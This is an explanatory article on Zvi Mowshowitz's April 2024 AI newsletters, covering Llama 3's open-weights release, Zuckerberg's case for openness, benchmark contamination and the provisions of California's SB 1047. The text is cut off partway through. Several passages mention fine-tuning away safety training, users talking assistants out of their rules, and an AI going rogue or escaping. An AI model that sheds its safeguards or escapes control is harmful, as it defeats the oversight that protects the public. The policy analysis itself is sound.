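# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundups of April 2024: Llama 3 and SB 1047

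## The weekly posts and how Mowshowitz judges AI news

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer in New York who publishes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a free newsletter that is now mostly about artificial intelligence. He was once a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, and he founded Balsa Research, a small non-profit that works on issues such as American shipping law. The core of the newsletter is a long weekly post on AI that covers topics from new products to arguments about human extinction. The series had reached number 165 by April 2026. In April 2024, the newsletter focused mainly on Meta's release of the language model Llama 3 and a sudden dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models.

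Mowshowitz thinks AI that surpasses humans could kill everyone, and says so most weeks. He also uses current AI almost every day, expects employment to hold up in the short to medium term, and describes people on his side of the AI debate as at least mild libertarians on almost everything else. In April 2024 he put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do whatever a human mind can) arriving within a year at closer to 1% than 2–4%, and said his estimate would have been much lower three years earlier.

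Mowshowitz calls himself a journalist, but his rules are looser than most journalists'. He lets sources put a remark off the record after making it. He also fixes typos in quotations, condenses them and moves paragraph breaks, mostly without marking the changes, so anyone who needs the exact words has to check the original. He says he cannot check everything at the speed he works, and he makes corrections in the online copy. *AI #61* (2024), for example, reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had hypnotised a willing user, a pseudonymous experimenter called Janus. In a later note he withdrew the example and apologised, though he still believed Claude could do it.

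### How a post is put together

The headings hardly change from week to week. The first two are "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility". Mowshowitz uses "mundane utility" to mean the ordinary usefulness of AI, as opposed to what future systems may do to the world. A typical entry, in *AI #62* (2024), covers software from Axon that drafts police reports from body-camera footage. One user in law enforcement reported an 82% reduction in writing time. Mowshowitz noted that the software seemed to use only the audio, which discards a lot of information.

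Deepfakes and spam follow under "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon", then jobs, new products, speculation about what comes next, and law under "The Quest for Sane Regulations". The posts then turn to the danger he takes most seriously. "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult" covers research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want from it. "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone" come next, followed by some jokes. Few readers want all of this, and in *AI #57* Mowshowitz told newcomers to choose which sections to read. Bold type in the table of contents marks the ones he thinks most important.

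Under each heading, Mowshowitz mostly quotes someone's post and responds to it. In one issue he quoted the technology writer Edward Zitron, who said he had met only one ChatGPT user in a year, a writer who wanted synonyms. Mowshowitz was baffled and replied that anyone not at least using the tools to learn things was missing out on great value.

Mowshowitz sometimes judges news by estimating probabilities. Janus had announced that Claude 3, released that March, sharply lowered the odds of catastrophe, and offered eight predictions in support. The AI researcher Leo Gao put a probability on each, and Mowshowitz added his own. The first prediction was that AI would start to shape research itself, not just polish its prose. Gao gave it 15% and Mowshowitz 75%, but Mowshowitz attributed at most five points of his estimate to Claude 3, since he had expected the change anyway. Much of his commentary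 separates how likely something is from how much the week's news should change that estimate.

### Some terms

A model's weights are the numbers set by its training. A company that releases open weights lets anyone download those numbers, run the model and modify it. People often loosely call this open source. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost, and it can remove behaviour as well as add it.

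In mid-April, Stability AI gave programmers access to version 3 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers, with a statement about safe and responsible practices. Mowshowitz thought the statement made sense while the model stayed on those servers. But if the company released the weights, as it planned to, he expected users to undo the safety training quickly. He could not work out what "safe" was supposed to mean, though he did not call the release irresponsible and leaned towards thinking society would survive the fake pornography.

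A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training measures how much computing power went into a model. A common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model of 2022 with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, comes out at about 6 × 10^23. A developer can do this sum before training starts, which is a large part of its appeal to people who write laws.

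Mowshowitz calls a model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 a "4-level model." A "5-level model" would be a full generation better.

### The calendar

| Issue | Date (2024) | Lead story |
|---|---|---|
| #58, *Stargate AGI* | 4 April | A reported Microsoft and OpenAI plan for a $100 billion data centre |
| #59, *Model Updates* | 11 April | New versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude |
| #60, *Oh the Humanity* | 18 April | Reviewers' verdict on the Humane AI pin |
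| #61, *Meta Trouble* | 25 April | Llama 3, and a 15% fall in Meta's shares |
| #62, *Too Soon to Tell* | 2 May | An unexplained model called "gpt2-chatbot" |

Mowshowitz's *AI #59* covered a busy week. According to Simon Willison's *Three major LLM releases in 24 hours (plus weeknotes)* (2024), Google made Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts a million tokens of text at once, generally available at 11:01 a.m. Pacific time on 9 April. OpenAI released its new GPT-4 Turbo the same day. Mowshowitz also covered the new model TimeGPT, Gemini's system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) and research on how persuasively AI can write.

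LessWrong, a discussion forum, carries copies of the posts, but their dates can be misleading. The automatic import of #61 failed, so its copy is dated 5 May, two days after the copy of #62.

Subjects too big for the weekly post get essays of their own. *RTFB* (2024), on LessWrong from 10 April, goes through a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington; the initials are an impolite instruction to read the bill. An essay on Llama 3 and Mark Zuckerberg's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came out before #61. On SB 1047 Mowshowitz had written a first reading in February, and he returned to it with *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024) on 2 May and an essay for the magazine Asterisk, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*

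### How he judges a model

His method starts with reading the document itself, but the document may be wrong. In #60 he relayed a claim that the paper behind Chinchilla, which explained how developers should divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more text, contained calculation errors. He found the claim entirely plausible, and one of the paper's lead authors, Sebastian Borgeaud, admitted to a bug in the code.

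He gives little weight to benchmarks, the standard tests whose scores companies advertise. The questions leak into the training text, so a model may have seen the answers. In #62 he reported that when researchers rebuilt GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, with fresh questions, the results exposed serious contamination. He advised readers to "mostly ignore the benchmarks and wait for people's reports", with a partial exception for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The same results made him think Meta was more scrupulous than he had expected, though he attacked the company over nearly everything else that month.

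Mowshowitz is more skeptical of demonstrations. When the Chinese company Stardust released a video of a remarkably dexterous robot, he told readers to presume the video was largely fake, but added that robots would soon be able to do such things.

He puts more trust in people who have tried the product and in the Arena, a website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. He applied this approach to four stories that spring.

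The easiest was the AI pin from the start-up Humane, a screenless device that people wore on their clothes and talked to. Marques Brownlee, a popular YouTube reviewer, titled his video "the worst product I've ever reviewed". Daniel Vassallo, an entrepreneur, complained that a reviewer with such reach had unconstrained power over a young company. Mowshowitz watched the review and found it careful. Brownlee had looked for the device's good points and kept asking why it did not connect to a phone, which also puzzled Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz then scanned dozens of Brownlee's other titles for habitual exaggeration and found nothing similar. He concluded that bad reviews do not help a company, but that a terrible product is mostly what kills it. He made an exception for independent computer games sold before they are finished, because a few early complaints about bugs long since fixed can make a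 good game fail. The pin did not last a year after that. Fortune's *The downfall of AI startup Humane* (2025) reported that the company was urging customers to save their photos and notes before it deleted them on 28 February 2025.

Devin, which the start-up Cognition had presented in March as an AI software engineer, was harder to judge. Cognition had shown it doing a job from the freelance site Upwork, but in April the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs argued from the footage that Devin had not delivered what the client asked for. The instructions it received did not match the job description, and it spent much of its time repairing bugs in its own code. Mowshowitz accepted most of this and added that much of the difficulty in such a job is working out what the client needs, which the demonstration skipped. He still thought there was something real behind the hype. His best evidence was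 testimonials from people he called generally credible, "but perhaps not fully objective". Relying on them is a weakness in his method, because the maker of an unreleased product chooses its early users. In *AI #101*, early in 2025, he noted another negative review of Devin.

He also disagreed when Sully Omar, a developer whose reports he often quotes, doubted that anyone outside the big laboratories could build a working AI engineer. Mowshowitz thought the laboratories had deliberately focused on the core models, which left room for others to get more out of those models.

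OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 update scored 49% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI, a research group, measured 46.5%, which was substantially better than the old version but below Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that the test is small and the confidence intervals overlap. Even with all 448 questions, a score near 48% has a margin of error of nearly five points either way from sampling alone, so these scores can't establish whether the update or Opus is better, or even that the update's two scores differ by more than chance. Omar had tried the update and noticed only a mild improvement. Mowshowitz settled on the view that the update was a solid gain within the same generation of models.

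At the end of April, a strong model named "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the Arena with no explanation and soon vanished. The name was odd, since GPT-2 was an OpenAI model from 2019. The model's replies named OpenAI as its maker, but Mowshowitz gave that little weight because Claude Opus, trained on an internet full of ChatGPT's output, constantly did the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked about GPT-2 in public. Mowshowitz discounted that too, because he thought Altman would have made the joke whether or not the model was OpenAI's. He was also unimpressed by some of the praise. One enthusiast reported that the model had solved an International Mathematical Olympiad problem, but Mowshowitz thought the problem was easy, and another commentator would have given the solution about three marks out of seven.

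A week later, *AI #63* reported Altman's confirmation that the model was not GPT-4.5, and tests that placed it at GPT-4 level. The model had also returned to the Arena under new names, and one user spotted error messages peculiar to OpenAI's systems, which is better evidence than what a chatbot says about itself. On 13 May, OpenAI released GPT-4o, and its staff confirmed that they had been testing a version on the Arena as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". By *AI #64*, Mowshowitz had made ChatGPT his default again, after spells with Gemini and Claude. GPT-4o was very fast and cost half as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

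### The month's safety news

Mowshowitz had to judge what went on inside companies from who left and what they said, since nothing like the Arena measures it. In the week of #60 he reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its superalignment team, the group responsible for controlling AI more capable than humans. He called the news very bad whether or not they had leaked anything, because the team was losing people. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment.

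Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation troubled Mowshowitz more. Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 70%, and the previous November his median estimate was four years until AI could automate 99% of jobs. Mowshowitz reasoned that if AGI is that close, OpenAI will probably be the one to build it, and a person who wants to reduce the danger has more leverage inside the company than outside. He concluded that Kokotajlo had presumably spoken up and threatened to leave, without success.

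The inference depends on the premise about leverage. A reader replied that competition already determined most of what the laboratories did, while governments were still undecided and could use someone like Kokotajlo. In May, Kokotajlo disclosed that he had refused to sign an exit agreement barring criticism of OpenAI, at the risk of losing his shares. He later founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

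Mowshowitz thought the government news was better. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced new leaders for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test advanced models. They included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. That same week, someone who wanted Christiano to get the job had told Mowshowitz that half the staff were threatening to walk out over the appointment. Mowshowitz guessed that the rumour had grown from a reporter finding two angry people. He thought the team was well balanced, with Mara Campbell brought in to get things done and Rob Reich and Mark Latonero closer to the ethical side of the debate.

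Mowshowitz listened to Ezra Klein's podcast interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, after someone described it to him as unhinged. He heard the opposite, which bothered him because Amodei expected AI to advance even faster than he did and understood the dangers, yet spoke as though all this were ordinary business. Amodei kept returning to the idea that nobody could stop the race because someone else would always continue it. "I mean, not with that attitude", Mowshowitz wrote. One interview is limited evidence about a company, and he was judging tone as much as content, but he said it had changed his view substantially. He now expected Anthropic to be mostly another competitor in the race, useful for its alignment research and the example of its own safety policies, but unhelpful in politics.

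## Llama 3 and the release of model weights

On 18 April 2024, Meta released two language models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, and put their weights online for almost anyone to download. The number in each name is how many billion weights the model has. A third model, with 405 billion weights, was still in training, and most people that spring called it the 400B. Meta also made Llama 3 the basis of Meta AI, the assistant it was adding to all its apps.

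The same day, Dwarkesh Patel published his interview with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In his essay on the release and the interview, Mowshowitz objected little to the release itself, but he was bothered that Zuckerberg would not say what would make Meta stop releasing model weights.

### The models

The main change from Llama 2 was far more training text. In *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*, Willison relayed notes from Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, who said Meta had gone from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, even for the 8B. By Chinchilla's rule for dividing a computing budget, a model of that size needs about 200 billion. But the rule covers only the cost of training, and Meta also has to run its models for a huge number of users. Training a small model for longer than the rule recommends costs more, but saves money each time someone uses the model. In Patel's interview,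 *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg said the 70B was still learning when training ended, but Meta had to choose between improving it and starting experiments for Llama 4.

The usual estimate of training compute gives these figures:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | 6 × weights × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 × 10^9 | 15 × 10^12 | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 × 10^9 | 15 × 10^12 | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
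| The 400B model | 405 × 10^9 | 15 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

Meta later reported that the largest model, which was trained on slightly more text, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, still below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047. The 8B model took a little more computing power to train than Chinchilla, which was almost nine times its size.

Zuckerberg said the 70B scored around 82 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and that the unfinished 405B was already at about 85. He said the 8B was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2. Meta also asked people to compare the 70B's answers with those of rival models, and the 70B won handily, though Meta had written the questions. The preview scores for the 405B were close to those of Claude 3 Opus. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was a disappointing 8,192 tokens, while Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted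 a million.

Mowshowitz distrusts benchmarks, so he looked to user votes on Chatbot Arena. Within weeks the 70B model had risen to the top of the site's English-language ranking. The site's operators reported in May that the model did best on open-ended writing and lost more often on mathematics, coding and harder questions generally. Its friendly tone may also have won it votes. A Platformer writer reported in *How Meta is paving the way for synthetic social networks* having seen Llama 3 do almost nothing that ChatGPT wasn't already doing in 2022.

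Mowshowitz found the 8B model's scores suspiciously high. He thought that with so much training text, test questions were even more likely than usual to have leaked into it. Two weeks later, the GSM8k study raised his opinion of Meta. Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 13% on the study's new questions. Among model families, Microsoft's Phi and those of the French company Mistral showed the clearest signs of having memorised the test.

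Meta reported strong revenue on 24 April but also heavy spending on AI, and its shares fell 15%. Mowshowitz opened #61 with the fall. According to Fortune's *You can't blame investors for being skeptical of Meta's enormous AI outlay* (2024), Zuckerberg asked for patience and said the stock had often been volatile while Meta was scaling up a product that did not yet earn money. Mowshowitz thought investors were underestimating AI. The fall had narrowed to about 11% by the close of trading on 25 April, and the shares recovered within months. The recovery doesn't show who was right about AI, because nearly all of Meta's revenue came from advertising.

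### Zuckerberg's case for open weights

Zuckerberg's main argument, he told Patel, was that although making a capable AI widely available may be bad, it is probably also bad for one institution to have an AI far stronger than everyone else's. A very intelligent AI, he said, might be like someone who went back a year or two in time knowing every security hole found since, and who could break into almost any system. He argued that society has coped with security holes partly through open-source software, because many people examine the code and then banks, hospitals and governments can all install the improved version. He wanted AI to spread in the same way, so that a weaker AI attacking a system would meet a stronger one defending it. He worried most about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI.

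He also had commercial reasons. Apple had repeatedly blocked features that Meta wanted to offer on the iPhone, and he did not want a few AI companies to have the same control over what Meta or anyone else could build. Meta had once published the designs of its servers and data centres. The industry standardised on them, volumes went up, prices fell, and Meta saved billions of dollars. If outsiders made Llama 10% cheaper to run, Meta would save a similar amount on tens of billions in spending. The argument about control also applies to ordinary users. As Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts it, open weights are the only way an AI can truly be the user's property.

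Patel pressed Zuckerberg on whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example by looking at a failed smallpox sample and explaining what to change. He argued that if fine-tuning is the only protection, someone else can fine-tune it away. Zuckerberg agreed that this was an issue. He said developers could try to keep certain knowledge out of a model, and conceded that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if no other AI was there to counter the threat.

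Zuckerberg said Meta would keep a model back if its abilities changed qualitatively in a way that made release irresponsible. The test was whether Meta could mitigate the bad behaviour, whatever form it took. He added that Meta does not open-source its products, and that giving the model away would be a "trickier economic calculation" if the model itself became the product. When Patel asked for a written policy that named the dangerous capabilities in advance, Zuckerberg called that a fair point on existential risk and returned to fraud and violence, the harms he expected from current models and probably the next generation or two.

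### Mowshowitz's argument

In Mowshowitz's reading, Meta's safety documents treat safety as a property of a particular deployment, meaning the model plus whatever filters and instructions a company puts around it. He thinks this is reasonable for people who use Meta AI as intended. It works less well for users who try to talk the assistant out of its rules, though no other company could stop them either. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and remove the safety training. Mowshowitz therefore judges an open model by the most dangerous thing it could do without its safeguards, and thinks safety testers should also have access to a version without them.

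A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it, cut off a user or shut it down. Once the company releases the weights, it can do nothing about the copies other people have, even if it discovers a dangerous ability a month later.

Mowshowitz also doubted that defenders would keep their advantage. Zuckerberg had said that Meta was winning its arms race with governments that interfere in elections because its AI improved faster than theirs. Mowshowitz saw this as a reason for Meta to keep its advantage. If attackers have the same model, the defender has to recognise bad content more easily than the attacker can produce it, and the attacker chooses where and how to strike. The comparison with open-source software is weakest in biology. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* begins with a strong presumption in favour of openness, partly because open models have helped researchers study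 how AI works. But it says that even if people manage to defend infrastructure, human bodies remain a roughly fixed and very vulnerable target.

Nora Belrose, a researcher then at the non-profit EleutherAI, sided with Zuckerberg. She argued that if biological weapons really are that deadly and hard to defend against, the world will be in serious trouble even without open AI, and restricting knowledge is probably not the best solution. Mowshowitz thought such arguments usually support the opposite conclusion, because anything that worsens a problem matters more when the problem has no other solution. He added that many possible crimes never happen because they would take a lot of work to figure out or don't occur to anyone, and a capable AI lowers both barriers. But one more open model changes little if a would-be attacker can already get equally good help elsewhere, and Mowshowitz allowed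 for this in his own estimates.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed with Zuckerberg that the risks were real and manageable, but warned that without some control over computing power, a single AI system could go rogue and gain an enormous advantage over humanity. He thought open models would be much safer if the big data centres were secure against takeover. Mowshowitz said more broadly that civilisation would have to be able to withstand whatever the released models can do, and he thought ensuring this would be much harder than not releasing them. In his view, governments would need the same controls on computing power and more, perhaps extending to personal computers and phones, because many small machines can work together.

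Mowshowitz compared the choice to preparing for a coming pandemic. A country can take few precautions and treat the sick. It can take some precautions, but too few to stop the disease, and endure the outbreak. Or it can take enough precautions to suppress the disease, after which life is mostly normal. With Covid-19, he wrote, people found the first and third options unacceptable and ended up with the second, which did not go well. For AI, the first option means releasing everything and hoping that competition leads to a good outcome. Critch's plan is the second option. Mowshowitz preferred the third, which is to stop sufficiently capable models before anyone releases them.

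The analogy assumes that someone has the power to suppress. That was easier to believe if, as Zuckerberg expected, energy shortages would limit who could train the largest models. Mowshowitz said this made his preferred option more practical than he had thought. He also accepted that no release is perfectly safe and that reasonable people were arguing about how much risk to accept. He opposed open weights only above some level of capability, which is different from wanting the ban on open models that critics said SB 1047 would impose.

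### The forecasts

Mowshowitz thought releasing the 8B and 70B models added "essentially epsilon" existential risk, meaning an amount close to zero. He called their release a normal business decision and expected ordinary misuse to be manageable too.

Mowshowitz put the chance that releasing the 400B model, or any other GPT-4-level model, would be directly safe at between 99% and 99.9%, compared with a world in which nobody ever opened a model that good. For Meta's own decision, he put it above 99.9%, since others would probably release similar models anyway. He worried more about indirect effects, such as the pressure on OpenAI and others to move faster and skip safety checks. He also saw some benefit in release, because if open models were going to expose weaknesses in email or social media, he wanted to find out while the models were still fairly weak.

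Mowshowitz named China and its companies as the obvious winners from the release of the 400B model, along with every other rival of the United States and every non-state actor. The licence required the largest companies to make a deal with Meta and barred everyone from using Llama's output to train other models. He expected American firms to obey the licence and foreign ones to ignore it. He thought the corporate losers would be OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, which would have to compete with a free product.

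His real concern began with Llama 4. He thought releasing that would probably be fine as well, but noticed that he wasn't confident.

### The 405B release

Meta released the 405B model on 23 July 2024 as part of Llama 3.1. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Mowshowitz called it clearly the best open model but, on early reports, weaker than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He again thought it more than 99% likely to be safe enough, based on experience with other GPT-4-level models, but he did not think Meta had shown this. Meta's testers had found that the model gave insignificant help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, but he would count the result only if they had used a version without safeguards.

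No catastrophe followed from any of the Llama 3 models, so the forecasts for the 8B and the 70B came true, and so did the one for the 405B as far as anyone can tell. This is weak evidence for his exact numbers, because someone who thought the 405B was 99% safe and someone who thought it was 99.99% safe would both have expected nothing to happen. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, suggested another reason why nothing had happened. He told critics in July 2024 that most attackers who used AI had used GPT-4, because they almost always want the better model. He thought the 405B might be the first open model they would prefer, because Meta cannot shut down a plainly malicious version of its model, as OpenAI can.

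Mowshowitz was dismayed when Zuckerberg argued at the launch that open AI would become the standard, as the operating system Linux had, and that there was little point in guarding weights because China would steal them anyway. Mowshowitz replied that public scrutiny makes Linux safer because a flaw in it mostly hurts the person running it, whereas a person running an AI may be willing to put others at risk. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power who supported the release, rejected the claim about theft. He argued that thieves keep what they steal to themselves, while a public release reaches everyone, and that a file of hundreds of gigabytes is easier to guard than an idea. Critch also welcomed the release but warned that the time was approaching when releasing a frontier model's weights would be irresponsible. Mowshowitz concluded that Meta intended to keep releasing models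 until someone stopped it.

China gained from Llama, but less directly than Mowshowitz had expected. DeepSeek's first language model, published before Llama 3, largely followed the design of the original Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. It built two of them on Llama and four on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. But DeepSeek and Alibaba trained their leading models from scratch, and there is no good public evidence that the 405B was essential to them. When Meta released the 405B, it also dropped its ban on using Llama's output to train other models, so American firms could use the output this way too.

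### Llama 4 and Meta's change of course

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, Mowshowitz's post on them, called them deeply disappointing. One reader worked out why Maverick might be weak. It has 400 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them for each token, and with 22 trillion training tokens the estimate is

6 × 17 × 10^9 × 22 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

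That is about a third of what Llama 3 70B took and a seventeenth of what the 405B took. Meta previewed a much bigger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, but did not release it alongside the other two. Mowshowitz's worry about Llama 4 was therefore never properly tested, because he had been thinking of a model well beyond GPT-4 and Meta did not release one.

The launch also undid the good opinion Mowshowitz had formed from the GSM8k study. Meta advertised a high Arena score from an experimental version tuned for conversation, but the model people could download ranked much lower. According to a reader who quoted him, Mowshowitz's main takeaway was to trust Meta less. Zuckerberg returned to Patel's podcast that spring and said, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could rank near the top.

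In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a proprietary model. No law had required this, so Mowshowitz was wrong to predict that Meta would keep opening its models until it was stopped. In the first Patel interview, Zuckerberg had named danger and commercial interest as possible reasons for holding back. Muse Spark fits the commercial reason at least as well as the one about danger, because Meta now had a model it wanted to treat as a product.

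Other developers have since far surpassed the GPT-4-level models that Mowshowitz was assessing. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. China ended up ahead in open models, which is close to what Mowshowitz feared, though mainly with models of its own.

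With gaps this short, one company's decision to keep its weights private does little to delay comparable open models, and suppressing them would require the Chinese laboratories to agree. The delay can still be useful in computer security, where Epoch AI measured a longer gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Defenders can use that time, and the better closed models, to find and repair flaws. Biology offers fewer quick repairs. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. That statement prompted *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* Open models have since overtaken Opus 4 in general ability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) warns that someone outside any regulator's reach could fine-tune an open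 model and evade its guardrails. Patel raised the same concern with Zuckerberg in his smallpox example, though no attack of this kind is known.

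## What SB 1047 and two federal proposals would have required

Mowshowitz reads the text of a proposed AI law before he trusts anyone's summary of it. He goes through it in order, noting what each provision seems to do, what confuses him, and where he would choose a different number. He did this in February 2024 with SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener had just introduced in California, and in April with a model bill for Congress from the Center for AI Policy. Four US senators published a third plan the week after.

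Zvi Mowshowitz isn't a lawyer, and he skips what looks like boilerplate. He used Google's Gemini to assess two sections on rulemaking in the Center's bill, and its output described the powers as unusually flexible but balanced by congressional review. Then Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, posted part of one of those sections as proof that the bill was authoritarian. Mowshowitz read it and agreed that one clause had to be removed. The clause would have let the new agency bring back a rule that Congress had rejected, as long as the agency changed one threshold or consequence by at least 20%.

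### Which models SB 1047 covered

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September. The version of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". These were models trained with either more than 10^26 FLOP or enough computing power that one could reasonably expect them to do at least as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

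The second test accounted for better training methods, which let later developers reach the same performance with less computing power. But the standard stayed fixed at 2024, so more developers would have met it over time. Mowshowitz expected this to take years, and he thought most latecomers would easily qualify for an exemption.

The February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had a looser performance test that mentioned "state-of-the-art" models without clearly fixing a year. Mowshowitz thought then that at most three existing models might qualify, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude, and he wasn't sure about Claude. In May he noted that the first threshold, 10^26 operations, was above the estimates for GPT-4 and the then-current Gemini. He was unsure about Meta's 400B model, which ended up below that threshold,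 so whether the bill covered it would have depended on the performance test.

The duties depended on "hazardous capability". This meant that someone could use the model to enable one of the following harms, in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
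- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be crimes if a human did them
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

One reader of Mowshowitz's February post wondered whether a model would meet the definition if it helped someone with a simple truck bomb, given the information already in public libraries. Another pointed to the words "significantly more difficult", which exclude help that adds little to what a library offers. The definition included abilities that outside experts could bring out only by fine-tuning the model, so a developer couldn't rely on a model's refusals if users could train them away. Mowshowitz judges open models by the same standard.

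A "derivative model" was any copy of another model, modified or not, or a combination of a model with other software. A model trained entirely independently was not derivative. Nearly all the duties applied only to the original developer.

Take a start-up that fine-tunes Llama 3 70B on a billion tokens of its own documents. By the usual estimate this takes

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP,

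about one part in 15,000 of what Meta spent on the original. The original itself used about a sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold, and its performance was nowhere near that of a model trained at the threshold. The start-up would have owed California nothing. It would not have needed an exemption or even a form. Had Llama 3 70B been a covered model, the duty to make it safe would have been Meta's.

But the definition did not limit the amount of further training. Mowshowitz noticed in May that a company could take someone else's open model, train it with any amount of computing power, and leave the original developer responsible.

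### A laboratory with a new model

Now suppose a laboratory plans a model with a trillion weights and 33 trillion training tokens. That comes to

6 × 10^12 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP,

twice the threshold, so the model is covered however well or badly it performs.

The laboratory could first consider a limited duty exemption. In February the bill required every developer of a new covered model to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The April text renamed this determination and made it optional. To claim the exemption, the laboratory would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A model would also qualify if it would score lower on all relevant benchmarks, and be no more capable in general, than either another exempt model or an uncovered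 model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The laboratory would then certify its reasons under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, and start training.

If the claim was an honest mistake, the laboratory would still comply with the law by reporting it and stopping the model until it met the ordinary duties. It would have 30 days to do this, counted from the end of training, not from when it discovered the mistake.

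A laboratory that hopes to beat every other model can't use the comparison with other models. Mowshowitz also doubted that anyone could know in advance that a model worth training would be safe. So such a laboratory would probably start training without an exemption, as the bill allowed.

It would then have to protect the weights against theft, including by "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled and well-funded attackers. It would need to be able to shut the model down promptly, with what the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes as a "kill switch". It would also have to follow relevant guidance from the Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the good practices of comparable developers.

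Most of the work would go into a written safety and security protocol. The laboratory would have to offer "reasonable assurance", an auditor's standard of high but not absolute confidence, that following the protocol would either keep it from producing a model with a hazardous capability or ensure that its safeguards were enough to prevent critical harm from such a capability. The protocol would have to state which tests and results would count as ruling out hazardous capability, how outside experts would fine-tune the model during testing, and when the laboratory would shut the model down. It would also need enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing procedure. Senior staff would be responsible for compliance with the protocol. The laboratory would have to send the Division a copy, and any changes within ten business days.

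After training, the laboratory would test the model. If the results were good enough under the laboratory's own protocol, it could certify the model as exempt and submit its methods and results. Most of the remaining duties would then no longer apply, and the laboratory could publish the weights.

If the results were not good enough, the laboratory could still release the model, but only with reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using it or a derivative to cause critical harm. The laboratory would also have to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace such harm to the model and the user responsible. It could not start training the model or release it while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

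Much would have depended on what a court found unreasonable. One reader objected that chainsaw manufacturers don't have to show that customers won't misuse their saws. Another replied that selling bazookas is illegal because customers might misuse them, so the question is whether a given model is more like a chainsaw or a bazooka.

After release, the laboratory would review its safeguards periodically and file a certificate every year, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certificate would describe the model's hazardous capabilities, the test results and the risk that the protocol might fail. The laboratory would also have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Incidents included stolen or escaped weights, a critical failure of controls, unauthorised use of a hazardous capability, and dangerous behaviour by the model that no user had asked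 for.

### Enforcement and the public bodies

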